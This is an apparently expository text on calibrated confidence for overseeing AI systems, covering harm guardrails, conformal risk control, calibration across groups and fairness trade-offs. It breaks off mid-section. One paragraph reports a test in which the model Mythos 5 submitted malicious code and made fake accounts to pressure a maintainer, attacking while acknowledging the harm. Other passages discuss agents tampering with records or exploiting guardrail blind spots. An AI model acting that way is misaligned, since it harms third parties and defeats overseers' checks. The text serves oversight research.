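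Measuring calibration on harmful actions alone exposes the guard that always states 0, because its error is 1, the worst possible. But nobody can pick out the harmful actions in advance, just as nobody can pick out the questions a model will get wrong. Even the calibrated detector therefore has an error of 0.94 on them, and the alarmist detector does better only because its numbers are higher. An overseer should read this error together with the error on harmless actions, which gets worse when a guard inflates its numbers. Groups that a guard can recognize beforehand, such as responses that follow a particular kind of reasoning, don't have this problem.

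How many labels does it take to check a rare probability? To measure a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an overseer needs about

n = 1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0005² ≈ 15,000

labelled cases, and only about 15 of them will be harmful. In general, measuring a small rate p to within half its value takes about 15/p cases, or 15 million for a rate of one in a million. It is cheaper to show only that a rate is below p. If about 3/p cases pass without any harm, the overseer can be 95% confident of that, so 3,000 harmless cases are enough for 0.1%.

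The labels also have to be extremely accurate. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless actions as harmful, the 10,000 actions will have about 50 false labels of harm in addition to the ten true ones. A guard whose stated probabilities correctly averaged 0.1% would then seem to underestimate harm by a factor of six.

Expected harm is even harder to measure, because one case can outweigh all the others. Suppose nine of the ten harmful actions cost $100 each and the tenth costs $1 million. The average cost over all 10,000 actions is about $100. A random sample of 1,000 actions has a 90% chance of leaving out the expensive one, and the estimate would then average about nine cents. Expected harm is a mean, so a system can in theory be calibrated about it, but an overseer may never have enough data to check.

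### Assuming the worst plausible theory

An overseer could ask for a probability of harm that is unlikely to be too low, rather than an accurate one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives limits of this kind. In its setup, several theories about the world are equally compatible with the data, and one is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm can give too low a figure, because the wrong theories can outweigh the right one. The highest estimate can't be lower than the right theory's estimate.

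Some theories fit the data better than others, so the method weighs each theory by its posterior probability. This is proportional to the theory's prior probability (how plausible it was before the data) multiplied by how probable it made the data. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder, and there are three theories about what is in it:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
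| Temporary files | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Some files still in use | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.024 |
| The only copy of some records | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the products, about 0.043. An overseer who blocks actions with a chance of harm above 0.05 would allow the deletion. The cautious method instead uses the chance of harm under the theory with the largest product. Here that theory is that some files are still in use, and its chance of harm is 0.3, so the overseer would block the deletion.

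Why should this number be an upper limit? Write τ* for the true theory, τ̃ for the theory with the largest product, and D for the data. Since no product is larger than that of τ̃,

P(τ̃ | D) × P(harm | τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) × P(harm | τ*)

If the observations are independent draws from the same source, each one raises the log-odds of the true theory against any rival, on average. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so P(τ* | D) ≥ P(τ̃ | D). The first inequality can then hold only if

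P(harm | τ̃) ≥ P(harm | τ*)

The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. It also doesn't establish how much data is enough. If the folder does hold the only copy of some records, the true chance of harm is 0.9. The limit of 0.3 is then far too low, because the data haven't yet made the true theory the most probable one.

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations usually aren't independent draws. Bengio and colleagues prove another result for this case. Their method ranks the theories from most to least probable and uses a small number α to decide which to keep. A theory is kept if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The limit is the highest chance of harm among the theories kept. In the example, an α of 0.05 keeps the top two theories and gives a limit of 0.3,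 while 0.01 keeps all three and gives 0.9.

This works because misleading data are unlikely to push the true theory's posterior far below its prior. The inverse of that posterior never rises on average, so the probability that it ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. This means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ times the prior. In that case, if α is smaller than δ times the prior, the true theory always stays on the list, and the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true chance of harm.

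The drawback is a very long list of theories. If the true theory has a prior of 1%, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.0005, so theories with only a tiny posterior can still block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent had to learn which arms gave the highest rewards, but the machine exploded if a reward went above a set level, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, because the guardrail rejected few actions. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average chance of harm. There were up to 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee would need an α below about 0.00005, well into the range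 where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its risk threshold was 10% per action. An episode lasted up to 25 actions, and 25 actions with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

Keeping unlikely theories can still help when labels are unreliable. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so the data can't favour either. If an agent then tampers with the records, the data will favour the wrong theory. With a small enough α, both theories are still on the list before the first tampering, so a guardrail that counts tampering as harm could block it.

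### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* by proposing a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the chance that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that chance is too high.

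Considering whether an action violates at least one plausible reading of a rule is much stricter than averaging over the readings. Suppose a rule has three plausible readings, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an action certainly violates the least likely one and neither of the others. The average chance of a violation is 0.1, but the chance that the action violates at least one reading is 1.

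The estimates would come from a neural network with limited computing power, so they would be uncertain. The proposal therefore includes a stricter threshold when an estimate's margin of error is wide. But this protects only against errors that the system can detect. If training never finds the theory that predicts disaster, that theory can't raise the estimate. The agent could also learn to propose actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. The proposal's stopgap is to adapt existing language models to estimate risk, without the stronger guarantees hoped for from a full Scientist AI.

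A guardrail outside the agent is useful even if the agent can recognize harm. In a July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no real-world harm resulted (AISI, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replications the model frequently attacked even when, asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

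### Limiting harm without calibrated probabilities

An overseer who wants to limit harm doesn't necessarily need either an accurate probability or a list of theories. CORA, the phone safeguard, uses conformal risk control, which turns any risk score into a rule for when to act. The agent carries out an action if its score is at or below a threshold, and the safeguard steps in otherwise. To set the threshold, the overseer chooses a budget α (unrelated to the α above) and collects n labelled actions. The threshold is the highest one for which

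(harmful actions at or below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 labelled actions and a budget of 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful ones. If the next action is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference, the chance that it is both harmful and carried out is at most 1%. This holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, though poor scores make the safeguard block more harmless actions.

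The guarantee covers harm as a share of all the actions an agent *proposes*, not of the actions it carries out. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the safeguard allows 100, of which ten are harmful. Those ten are 1% of the proposed actions, so the 1% budget has held, but they are 10% of the actions carried out. Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as keeping harm to 1% of the agent's autonomous actions, which is more than the formula guarantees.

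Rare harm is a problem here too. If only 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, a safeguard that blocks nothing already meets a budget of 1%. A budget of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 labelled actions, because the formula adds one extra harmful action to the count. Exchangeability also rarely holds exactly, because an agent's successive actions depend on one another, and apps and attacks change over time. Feng and colleagues try to reduce these problems by keeping related actions together when they split the data and by giving more weight to labelled actions from commonly used apps.

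Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 150 harmful and 150 benign phone tasks. It intervened needlessly at a rate of 19.23% on the harmful tasks and 0.42% on the benign ones. It was much better than the unguarded agents at identifying when to intervene. But its harm rate on the harmful tasks was 4.37%, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, a phone agent with no safeguard. In tests of CORA's components, they used a budget of 5%, which an agent with AutoGLM's harm rate would meet without any safeguard.

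## Is a system calibrated on average also calibrated for each group?

CORA's budget limits harm across all the actions an agent proposes, so it could be met even if nearly all the harm fell on the users of one app. Average calibration figures have the same weakness, because overconfidence in one group can offset underconfidence in another. Researchers have looked for this problem in language models by comparing calibration across patients, languages, topics and styles of reasoning.

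### One added sentence about a patient

In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) gave nine models 2,364 multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams. Each question describes a patient, and the researchers added one sentence that they intended to be irrelevant to the answer, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" or "The patient is Catholic". They estimated confidence from agreement among ten sampled answers, so confidence is 1 if all ten agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two options.

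These are the changes for four of the models after the sentence about homosexuality. The last column gives the change in Brier score when the sentence said "heterosexual" instead.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy (points) | Confidence (points) | ECE (points) | Brier score | Brier score, "heterosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −7.21 | −5.49 | +1.87 | +32.0% | +13.5% |
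| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −2.92 | −2.56 | +1.85 | +29.3% | +13.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −3.05 | −0.13 | +1.49 | +10.8% | +9.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −1.35 | −1.27 | +0.01 | +6.0% | −1.6% |

Accuracy fell in all nine models, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. Part of the effect comes from adding any sentence about sexual orientation, since "heterosexual" also raised most models' Brier scores. The size of the drop also depends on the wording. OpenBioLLM's loss of accuracy halved to 3.5 points when the same information was in the opening description of the patient.

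A model's Brier score can get worse even if the model stays calibrated, because the score also gets worse when answers become harder to predict. A system that always stated its exact average accuracy would be perfectly calibrated, but if its accuracy fell as GPT-5.1's did, from 89.2% to 87.9%, its Brier score would rise from 0.096 to 0.107, or about 11%. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by only 6%, its confidence fell almost as much as its accuracy, and its ECE hardly changed. The sentence made GPT-5.1 slightly less accurate, but there is little sign that it made it less calibrated. Testoni and Calixto acknowledge in an appendix that the Brier score isn't a pure measure of calibration.

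For the other eight models, ECE rose by 0.8 to 3.6 points, which is better evidence of a modest loss of calibration. GPT-4.1-mini is the most worrying case in the table because its accuracy fell by three points while its confidence barely changed. A clinic that referred low-confidence cases to a doctor would have had almost no extra warning.

Testoni and Calixto also report that mentioning both sexual orientation and religion often did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. But in their figures, accuracy follows this pattern in only eight of the 27 combinations of model and religion.

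When the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, the sentence about homosexuality still lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 3.8 points, from 69.3%. In one case, the model had correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis. With the sentence added, it attributed the failure to HIV instead, and its confidence stayed high.

### English and other languages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages. Their measure of confidence was the probability that a model gave to the option it chose. These are the results for four of the families on a set of questions in 15 languages:

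| | ECE: English | ECE: other languages | AUROC: English | AUROC: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

ECE was higher outside English for every model family except Olmo3, which was badly calibrated in English too. AUROC was lower outside English for all eight families. Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, which its developers built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them.

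Llama 3's fivefold gap in ECE needs some caution because its reported figures for Chinese are inconsistent. Its ECE is 0.419 and its Brier score is 0.196. An average gap of 0.419 between confidence and accuracy contributes at least 0.419², or about 0.176, to the Brier score. That leaves only 0.02 for uncertainty about which answers are right, which is possible only if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. But its AUROC is 0.51, no better than chance. The AUROC results are a safer basis for concluding that confidence is less useful outside English.

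More training data in other languages may improve calibration outside English. Qwen2.5's training text covered 29 languages, and its expected calibration error was 5.5 points higher in other languages than in English. For Qwen3, which was trained on text in 119 languages, the gap was 1.6 points.

Zhou and colleagues also found that they could get better-calibrated confidence from inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and people normally read its probabilities from the last one. The last layer worked best for English, but a slightly earlier layer gave better-calibrated probabilities for most other languages, perhaps because training mostly on English text shapes the last layer most strongly. An overseer who sees only a model's text can't use this method.

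### Correcting confidence by topic

An overseer who knows which groups matter can try to correct the confidence for each of them. In 2024, Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to language models' confidence. Unlike a lender's records, which list each applicant's attributes, questions to a chatbot arrive without labels, so the researchers had to create the groups. They clustered questions with similar meanings, and they also had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involves mathematics.

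The error measure is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so its square root gives a typical gap. On medical questions, the typical gap was about 25 percentage points at first, 23 after ordinary recalibration and 8 after multicalibration. On law questions, it went from 36 to 22 to 9. But on religion questions, multicalibration left a larger gap than ordinary recalibration did, 25 points compared with 18.

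In these tests, the basic multicalibration algorithm had a higher squared error than ordinary recalibration on all six question sets, because it kept correcting small subsets of answers whose errors were partly due to chance. Detommaso and colleagues improved it by correcting larger subsets, such as all answers in a group with a confidence of 0.7 or less. They also stopped the algorithm when its corrections no longer helped on separate data. The improved version beat ordinary recalibration on five of the six question sets, though mostly by small margins.

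Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, applied the idea to the separate claims in biographies. Two small models wrote about 8,541 people, whom the researchers sorted into 77 overlapping groups by attributes such as sex. In one test, Llama 2 rated its confidence in each claim from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings into probabilities:

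| Typical gap (points) | All claims | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 13 | 26 |
| After ordinary recalibration | 1 | 26 |
| After correction using the groups | 2 | 9 |

Ordinary recalibration almost eliminated the overall error but did not help the worst group. The worst of 77 groups will always look bad partly by chance, but chance can't be the main explanation here, since the correction that used the groups reduced the worst gap to 9 points. That correction was a simple logistic regression that predicted whether a claim was true from the original confidence and the person's group memberships.

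Liu and Wu found the same problem with whole biographies. Their method removed doubtful claims so that a chosen share of the biographies, such as 80%, should contain no false claims. It came very close to its target overall, but in some tests it missed it for individual groups by about ten percentage points on average.

### Groups based on how the model reasoned

Grouping by topic suits an overseer who cares about medicine or law, but errors may differ more between other kinds of groups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) added groups based on a model's written reasoning.

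Qwen3-8B answered questions from four sets, and the researchers used a separate prompt to ask it whether each answer was correct. The probability it gave to "True" over "False" was the initial confidence. Gemma4-31B, a larger model from another family, then read only the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it expressed uncertainty, treated at least two answers as plausible, corrected itself, or checked a step by another method. Each question defined a group, and the researchers multicalibrated the confidence on these groups together with groups based on topic.

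Their clearest example comes from computer security. After multicalibration by topic alone, answers given 70% to 80% confidence looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. The reasoning behind them told a different story:

| | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| All other reasoning | 76.4% | 90.6% |

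An overseer who treated all these answers alike would trust half of the wrong-looking ones too much and check too many of the others. The sample is small, with 53 answers in the second row and, by calculation, 34 in the first, so the true accuracy in the first row could easily be 35% or 65%. The researchers also picked this example from many combinations of topic, confidence and reasoning. But chance alone is unlikely to produce a 40-point difference.

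The results on all four question sets are better evidence of how much the reasoning groups help:

| Brier score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recalibration | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics only | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning only | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

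These reductions came from giving different confidence to answers that the topic groups had lumped together, which reduces the grouping loss. The system did not become better calibrated by topic, since average and worst-topic calibration errors were about the same with and without the reasoning groups.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that adding groups beyond the topic groups can lower the squared error only if an added group needs a larger correction than any topic group at some step, or still needs correcting after the topic groups have been corrected. Even then, the error may not fall.

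The reasoning groups improved calibration within topics even when the researchers did not use topics in the correction. On MMLU, the typical gap in the worst topic was about 25 points after ordinary recalibration and 17 after correction by reasoning alone. This is probably because the same errors recur across topics. In six topics the researchers examined, ordinary recalibration left confidence too high for answers whose reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low for the rest.

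Corrections based on reasoning also carried over better to new questions. The researchers tested all twelve ways of learning corrections on one question set and applying them to another. Topics and reasoning together always beat topics alone, and reasoning alone was usually best. When corrections learned on MMLU were applied to TriviaQA, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.272 with topics and 0.184 with reasoning.

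Some corrections made scores worse when applied to a different dataset. Qwen3-8B answers only 21% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 83% on MMLU. Topic corrections learned on PopQA worsened its Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 with no correction to 0.432. Corrections learned from reasoning alone worsened it only to 0.240.

The method needs only a stable relationship between features of the written reasoning and errors in confidence. The reasoning doesn't have to accurately describe how the model reached its answer. But the relationship could change if a developer trained the model to get high confidence scores, since the model might learn to stop expressing doubt, so Fedorova and colleagues keep the scores out of training.

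They also tried the method on a safety task, in which Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether a chatbot's response was unsafe and the target was a human reviewer's verdict. With the original ten questions, adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106. Adding five questions about safety, such as whether the reasoning described a concrete way the response could cause harm, lowered it to 0.102.

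But the typical gap in the worst topic rose from 26 points with topics alone to 33 with all fifteen questions. This increase could be due to chance, since the worst topic is hard to measure precisely. Still, an overseer mainly worried about one dangerous topic shouldn't accept a better average as evidence that confidence is better calibrated there.

### Finding groups nobody has named

So far, someone has had to choose the groups or the questions that define them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar look for miscalibrated regions without this step. They start with each answer's residual, the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the confidence. At 0.8 confidence, a right answer has a residual of 0.2 and a wrong one has −0.8.

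A single residual says little, so the method trains a small neural network to place each question at a point in space, and averages the residuals of nearby questions:

local error at x = Σ K(x, xᵢ) × rᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the residual of question i, and K is a weight that shrinks as xᵢ gets farther from x. A negative local error means overconfidence, and a positive one means underconfidence.

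The network learns to make the average squared local error as large as possible, which leads it to separate the groups. The earlier system gave 0.8 to every answer and was right 95% of the time on one half of its questions and 65% on the other. If the network mixes the halves together, every local error is about 0. If it separates them, the local errors are 0.15 and −0.15, and their average square is 0.0225, which is the grouping loss.

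The network could score even higher by placing every question far from the others. Each local error would then be the question's own residual, and the average square would be 0.16. But the network would only have memorized which answers happened to be right. To prevent this, the method penalizes questions with too few neighbours. The researchers also choose its settings by checking whether the local errors improve the confidence on separate data.

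On the artificial dataset described earlier, with its three hidden clusters, the estimated local errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested 48 combinations of twelve base models and four datasets. In 18 of them, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. The worst region contained 41% of the test cases on average.

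One of the datasets contains pairs of chatbot responses, and the model predicts which response a person preferred. Qwen3-8B looked only moderately miscalibrated overall, but the method found large regions where it was overconfident and others where it was underconfident. The dataset's own division into "helpful" and "harmless" examples didn't reveal these regions.

Ordinary recalibration reduced the overall calibration error but often made confidence less accurate where it had been good. Correcting each case by its local error improved confidence where it had been poor, without making it worse elsewhere. In several model families, larger models had more uneven errors than smaller ones, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

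The method finds regions of the network's space where confidence is wrong, but it doesn't explain why or name the regions. An overseer would have to read examples from a region to find out what they have in common. The tests also covered only base models.

### Why calibrated groups can have unequal errors

Even when confidence is calibrated in every group, the errors can differ greatly between groups. Suppose a system answers 100 questions in English and 100 in Swahili. An overseer accepts every answer given with 0.9 confidence and sends every answer given with 0.4 confidence to a reviewer.

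| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 0.9 | 80, of which 72 right | 20, of which 18 right |
| Answers at 0.4 | 20, of which 8 right | 80, of which 32 right |
| Right overall | 80% | 50% |
| Right answers sent to review | 8 of 80 (10%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |

The system is perfectly calibrated in both languages. But most correct Swahili answers have to wait for a reviewer, and wrong English answers are ten times as likely as wrong Swahili answers to avoid review.

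*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2017) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) prove that conflicts like this are generally unavoidable when groups have different base rates, which here means different shares of right answers.

A short calculation shows why. Let b be the base rate in a group, m₁ the average confidence in its right answers and m₀ the average confidence in its wrong ones. If the group is calibrated, its average confidence equals its base rate:

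b × m₁ + (1 − b) × m₀ = b

Rearranging gives

b / (1 − b) = m₀ / (1 − m₁)

In the example, m₁ is 0.85 and m₀ is 0.60 for English, so both sides equal 4. For Swahili, m₁ is 0.58 and m₀ is 0.42, so both sides equal 1. If the two languages had the same m₁ and m₀, their base rates would have to be equal too. The only exception is a system that gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, because the right-hand side is then 0/0.

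Chouldechova's version concerns decisions such as accepting or rejecting. If v is the share of accepted answers that are right, then

share of wrong answers accepted = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × share of right answers accepted

With v at 0.9 in both languages, the formula gives 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.40 for English and 1 × 1/9 × 0.36 = 0.04 for Swahili. If accepted answers were equally reliable in both languages and the overseer accepted the same share of right answers in each, wrong answers would still be four times as likely to be accepted in English as in Swahili.

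The overseer could keep the calibrated numbers and use a different rule for each language. To send only 10% of the right Swahili answers to review, as in English, the overseer would have to accept about 84% of the Swahili answers given 0.4 confidence, chosen at random. The overseer would then also accept 85% of the wrong Swahili answers. The conflict gets smaller if the system becomes more accurate in Swahili or better at detecting its own mistakes, but recalibrating its confidence can't remove it.

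### Changing only the patient's gender

Calibration in each group also doesn't show that a system would treat a person the same way if they belonged to another group. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models assign emergency patients an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The cases came from real hospital records, with invented first names. For 9,346 of them, the researchers made a copy that changed only the patient's gender and name.

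DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the man and the woman different urgency levels in 12.0% of pairs. It rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the man. For chest pain, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in ten. When the researchers changed only the gender and kept the name, the overall ratio was still 1.57.

Much of the 12.0% may be random variation between runs. In another test, the researchers removed the name, age and gender, which should have made the two versions of a case identical, but DeepSeek still gave them different levels in 11.9% of pairs. Random variation should not favour men, and the ratio in that test was 1.00, so the direction of the changes is better evidence of bias than their number.

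Yet DeepSeek's levels looked equally well calibrated for women and men. The models didn't state probabilities, so "calibration" here means that women and men given the same level were admitted to hospital at similar rates. The researchers counted transfers and deaths as admissions. Among patients whom DeepSeek put at level 3, the admission rate was 43% for both women and men. The largest difference at any level was 1.3 percentage points.

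The two results are compatible because they compare different people. Calibration compares the women at level 3 with the men at level 3, who came in with different illnesses. The gender swap compares each patient with a copy with the same symptoms. The bias also had a fairly small net effect. Changes that disadvantaged the woman outnumbered the opposite changes by about 410, or 4% of all pairs, which might not be enough to shift admission rates noticeably.

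Hospital admission is also an imperfect target. If doctors were slower to admit women than men with the same symptoms, a model with the same bias could look well calibrated.

Young and Matthews point out that this isn't an instance of Chouldechova's theorem, which concerns error rates in groups, not changes to individual cases. But calibration and equal treatment can conflict here too. Suppose 30% of women and 50% of men with certain symptoms need admission. A system that ignores gender would have to give both groups the same probability. If the groups are the same size, a system calibrated on average would give 40%, ten points too high for women and ten points too low for men.

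A hospital that wants to know about both properties has to test for each separately. The gender swap is the easier test because it doesn't require outcome data, so the hospital could run it before the model assesses any real patients.

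## When is a calibrated number enough to decide on?

An overseer usually wants a confidence number in order to choose between actions, such as accepting a system's output or sending it to a reviewer. Suppose that accepting gains g if the event the overseer cares about happens and loses l if it doesn't, and that sending the output to review counts as 0. If the event has probability p, accepting is worth p × g − (1 − p) × l on average. This is above zero when

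p > l / (g + l)

If accepting a correct answer gains 1 and accepting a wrong one loses 4, the threshold for accepting is 4/5, or 0.8. If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 0.5, as in the scoring rule of the factual-recall test described earlier. If review is worth r instead of 0, the threshold becomes (l + r) / (g + l), where g is the gain and l is the loss. A review with a net value of -0.5 would lower the threshold in the first example from 0.8 to 0.7.

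A wrong decision does little harm when the chance of success, p, is close to the threshold. If a success gains 1 and a failure loses l, a decision on the wrong side of the threshold lowers the average payoff by (1 + l) × |p − threshold|. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses this formula to score models. When l is 4, the threshold is 0.8, so accepting an output with a 0.78 chance of success loses 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 on average, while accepting one with a 0.5 chance loses 1.5.

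A calibrated number isn't necessarily very useful to the overseer, as Systems A and B from the first section show. With a threshold of 0.8, an overseer using System B accepts the 50 answers marked 0.9, of which 45 are correct and 5 are wrong. Each wrong answer loses four times what a correct one gains, so the net gain is 45 − 4 × 5 = 25. System A marks every answer 0.6, so the overseer accepts none and gains nothing.

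A developer can also leave the decision to the model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a reward of 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for "IDK", so answering has a higher expected reward than "IDK" only if p is above τ. This rewards the model for following the rule, but the model may estimate p poorly or use it badly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B gave its own confidence too little weight compared with the threshold in its instructions. When the threshold rose by 10 points, the model's confidence had to rise by about 15 points for it to be as likely to answer as before.

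### Why trusting calibrated numbers causes no regret

To trust a number is to treat it as the true probability and take the action with the highest expected payoff. Once the outcomes are known, the overseer can ask whether a consistent change would have been better, such as sending to review everything that was in fact accepted. *Swap regret* is the most that such changes could have added to the average payoff:

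max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [U(σ(a_t), y_t) − U(a_t, y_t)]

Here a_t is the action in case t, y_t is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, U is the payoff, and σ is a rule that replaces each action with another or leaves it unchanged. External regret, a weaker notion, is limited to rules that replace every action with one fixed action.

Predictions are perfectly calibrated if and only if every decision maker who trusts them has no swap regret. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Foster and Vohra (1997).

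One direction has a short proof. Take all the cases in which the overseer chose some action a, and sort them by stated confidence. At confidence p, calibration means that the event happened in a share p of the cases, so any action b would have earned an average of

p × U(b, 1) + (1 − p) × U(b, 0)

This is what the overseer calculated before choosing, and a came out highest. Replacing a with b therefore can't raise the average payoff at any level of confidence, so it can't raise the overall average.

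By the same argument, no other rule for turning these numbers into actions would have given the overseer a higher average payoff, even one that treated 0.85 and 0.95 differently. The overseer's average payoff is also exactly the one calculated from the numbers. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos et al., 2025) calls these guarantees "no regrets" and "no surprises".

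To prove the converse, we need only one decision maker who regrets trusting miscalibrated numbers. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses someone who names a probability and receives a payoff of 1 minus the squared error. If the event happens in only half the cases marked 0.7, this person names 0.7 but would have gained 0.2² = 0.04 more per case, on average, by naming 0.5.

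### When the payoff depends on something else

The payoff U(a, y) in this theorem depends only on the action and on whether the predicted event happened. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) states a similar assumption explicitly, but it is easy to overlook. If an overseer has a calibrated number for one event but their payoff depends on another, the theorem gives them no guarantee.

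Suppose that accepting a solution gains 1 if its argument is valid and loses 4 if it isn't. The overseer should accept if the chance of a valid argument is above 0.8. The system gives a confidence of 0.9, which is perfectly calibrated about the final answer, and the overseer reads it as confidence in the argument. Accepting then seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 per solution. If only 54% of the arguments are valid, as in the earlier example of right answers with invalid proofs, it is really worth

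0.54 × 1 − 0.46 × 4 = −1.3

Over 100 solutions, the overseer expects to gain 50 but loses 130. Sending them all to review would have avoided that loss. The result falls short of the expectation by 1.8 per solution, which is (g + l) times the difference between the two probabilities, or 5 × 0.36. Recalibrating the system against an answer key wouldn't help, because its confidence in the answer is already perfectly calibrated.

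Whether the wrong target leads to a wrong decision depends on the stakes:

| | Invalid argument costs 4 | Invalid argument costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Expected payoff per solution at 0.9 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| Actual payoff per solution | −1.30 | +0.08 |
| Better action | Review | Accept |

In the second column, both 0.9 and 0.54 are above the threshold, so the overseer is right to accept but gains a tenth of what they expected. Accepting is no longer worthwhile once the loss from an invalid argument is more than about 1.17 times the gain from a valid one.

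The assumption can also fail when the target is right but some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, and ten are wrong. Each correct answer gains 1 point. Eighty of the questions are routine, and an error on one of them loses 1 point. The other 20 are about drug doses, and an error on one of those loses 16. The average loss per error, taken over all 100 questions, is 4 points, so the overseer uses a threshold of 0.8, accepts every answer and expects a net gain of 50. If both kinds of question have the same error rate, eight errors are on routine questions and two are on doses, and the net gain is 90 − 8 − 32 = 50. But if two are on routine questions and eight are on doses, the result is 90 − 2 − 128 = −40, although the system is just as well calibrated.

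A separate threshold for each kind of question would have helped here. For drug doses it would be 16/17, or about 0.94, so those answers would go to review. But separate thresholds are safe only if the system is calibrated within each kind of question, so Zhao and colleagues leave decision rules that depend on the case itself to multicalibration.

Overseers may also have information of their own. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 0.7, and the overseer finds 50 of them convincing. Of the convincing answers, 47 are right, and of the other 50, 23 are right. An overseer who uses only the 0.7 accepts none of them, but accepting the convincing ones would gain 47 − 4 × 3 = 35. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rules that use the number alone. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proposes fitting the system's confidence to the person using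 it, and proves that multicalibration with respect to that person's own confidence is sufficient. In the example, such a system would state 0.94 for the convincing answers and 0.46 for the others.

### Fifty men and fifty women

The theorem's guarantee is an average over a population, so trusting a calibrated number can help overall and do harm within a group. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, gives an example from medicine, where researchers often judge a risk score by its net benefit:

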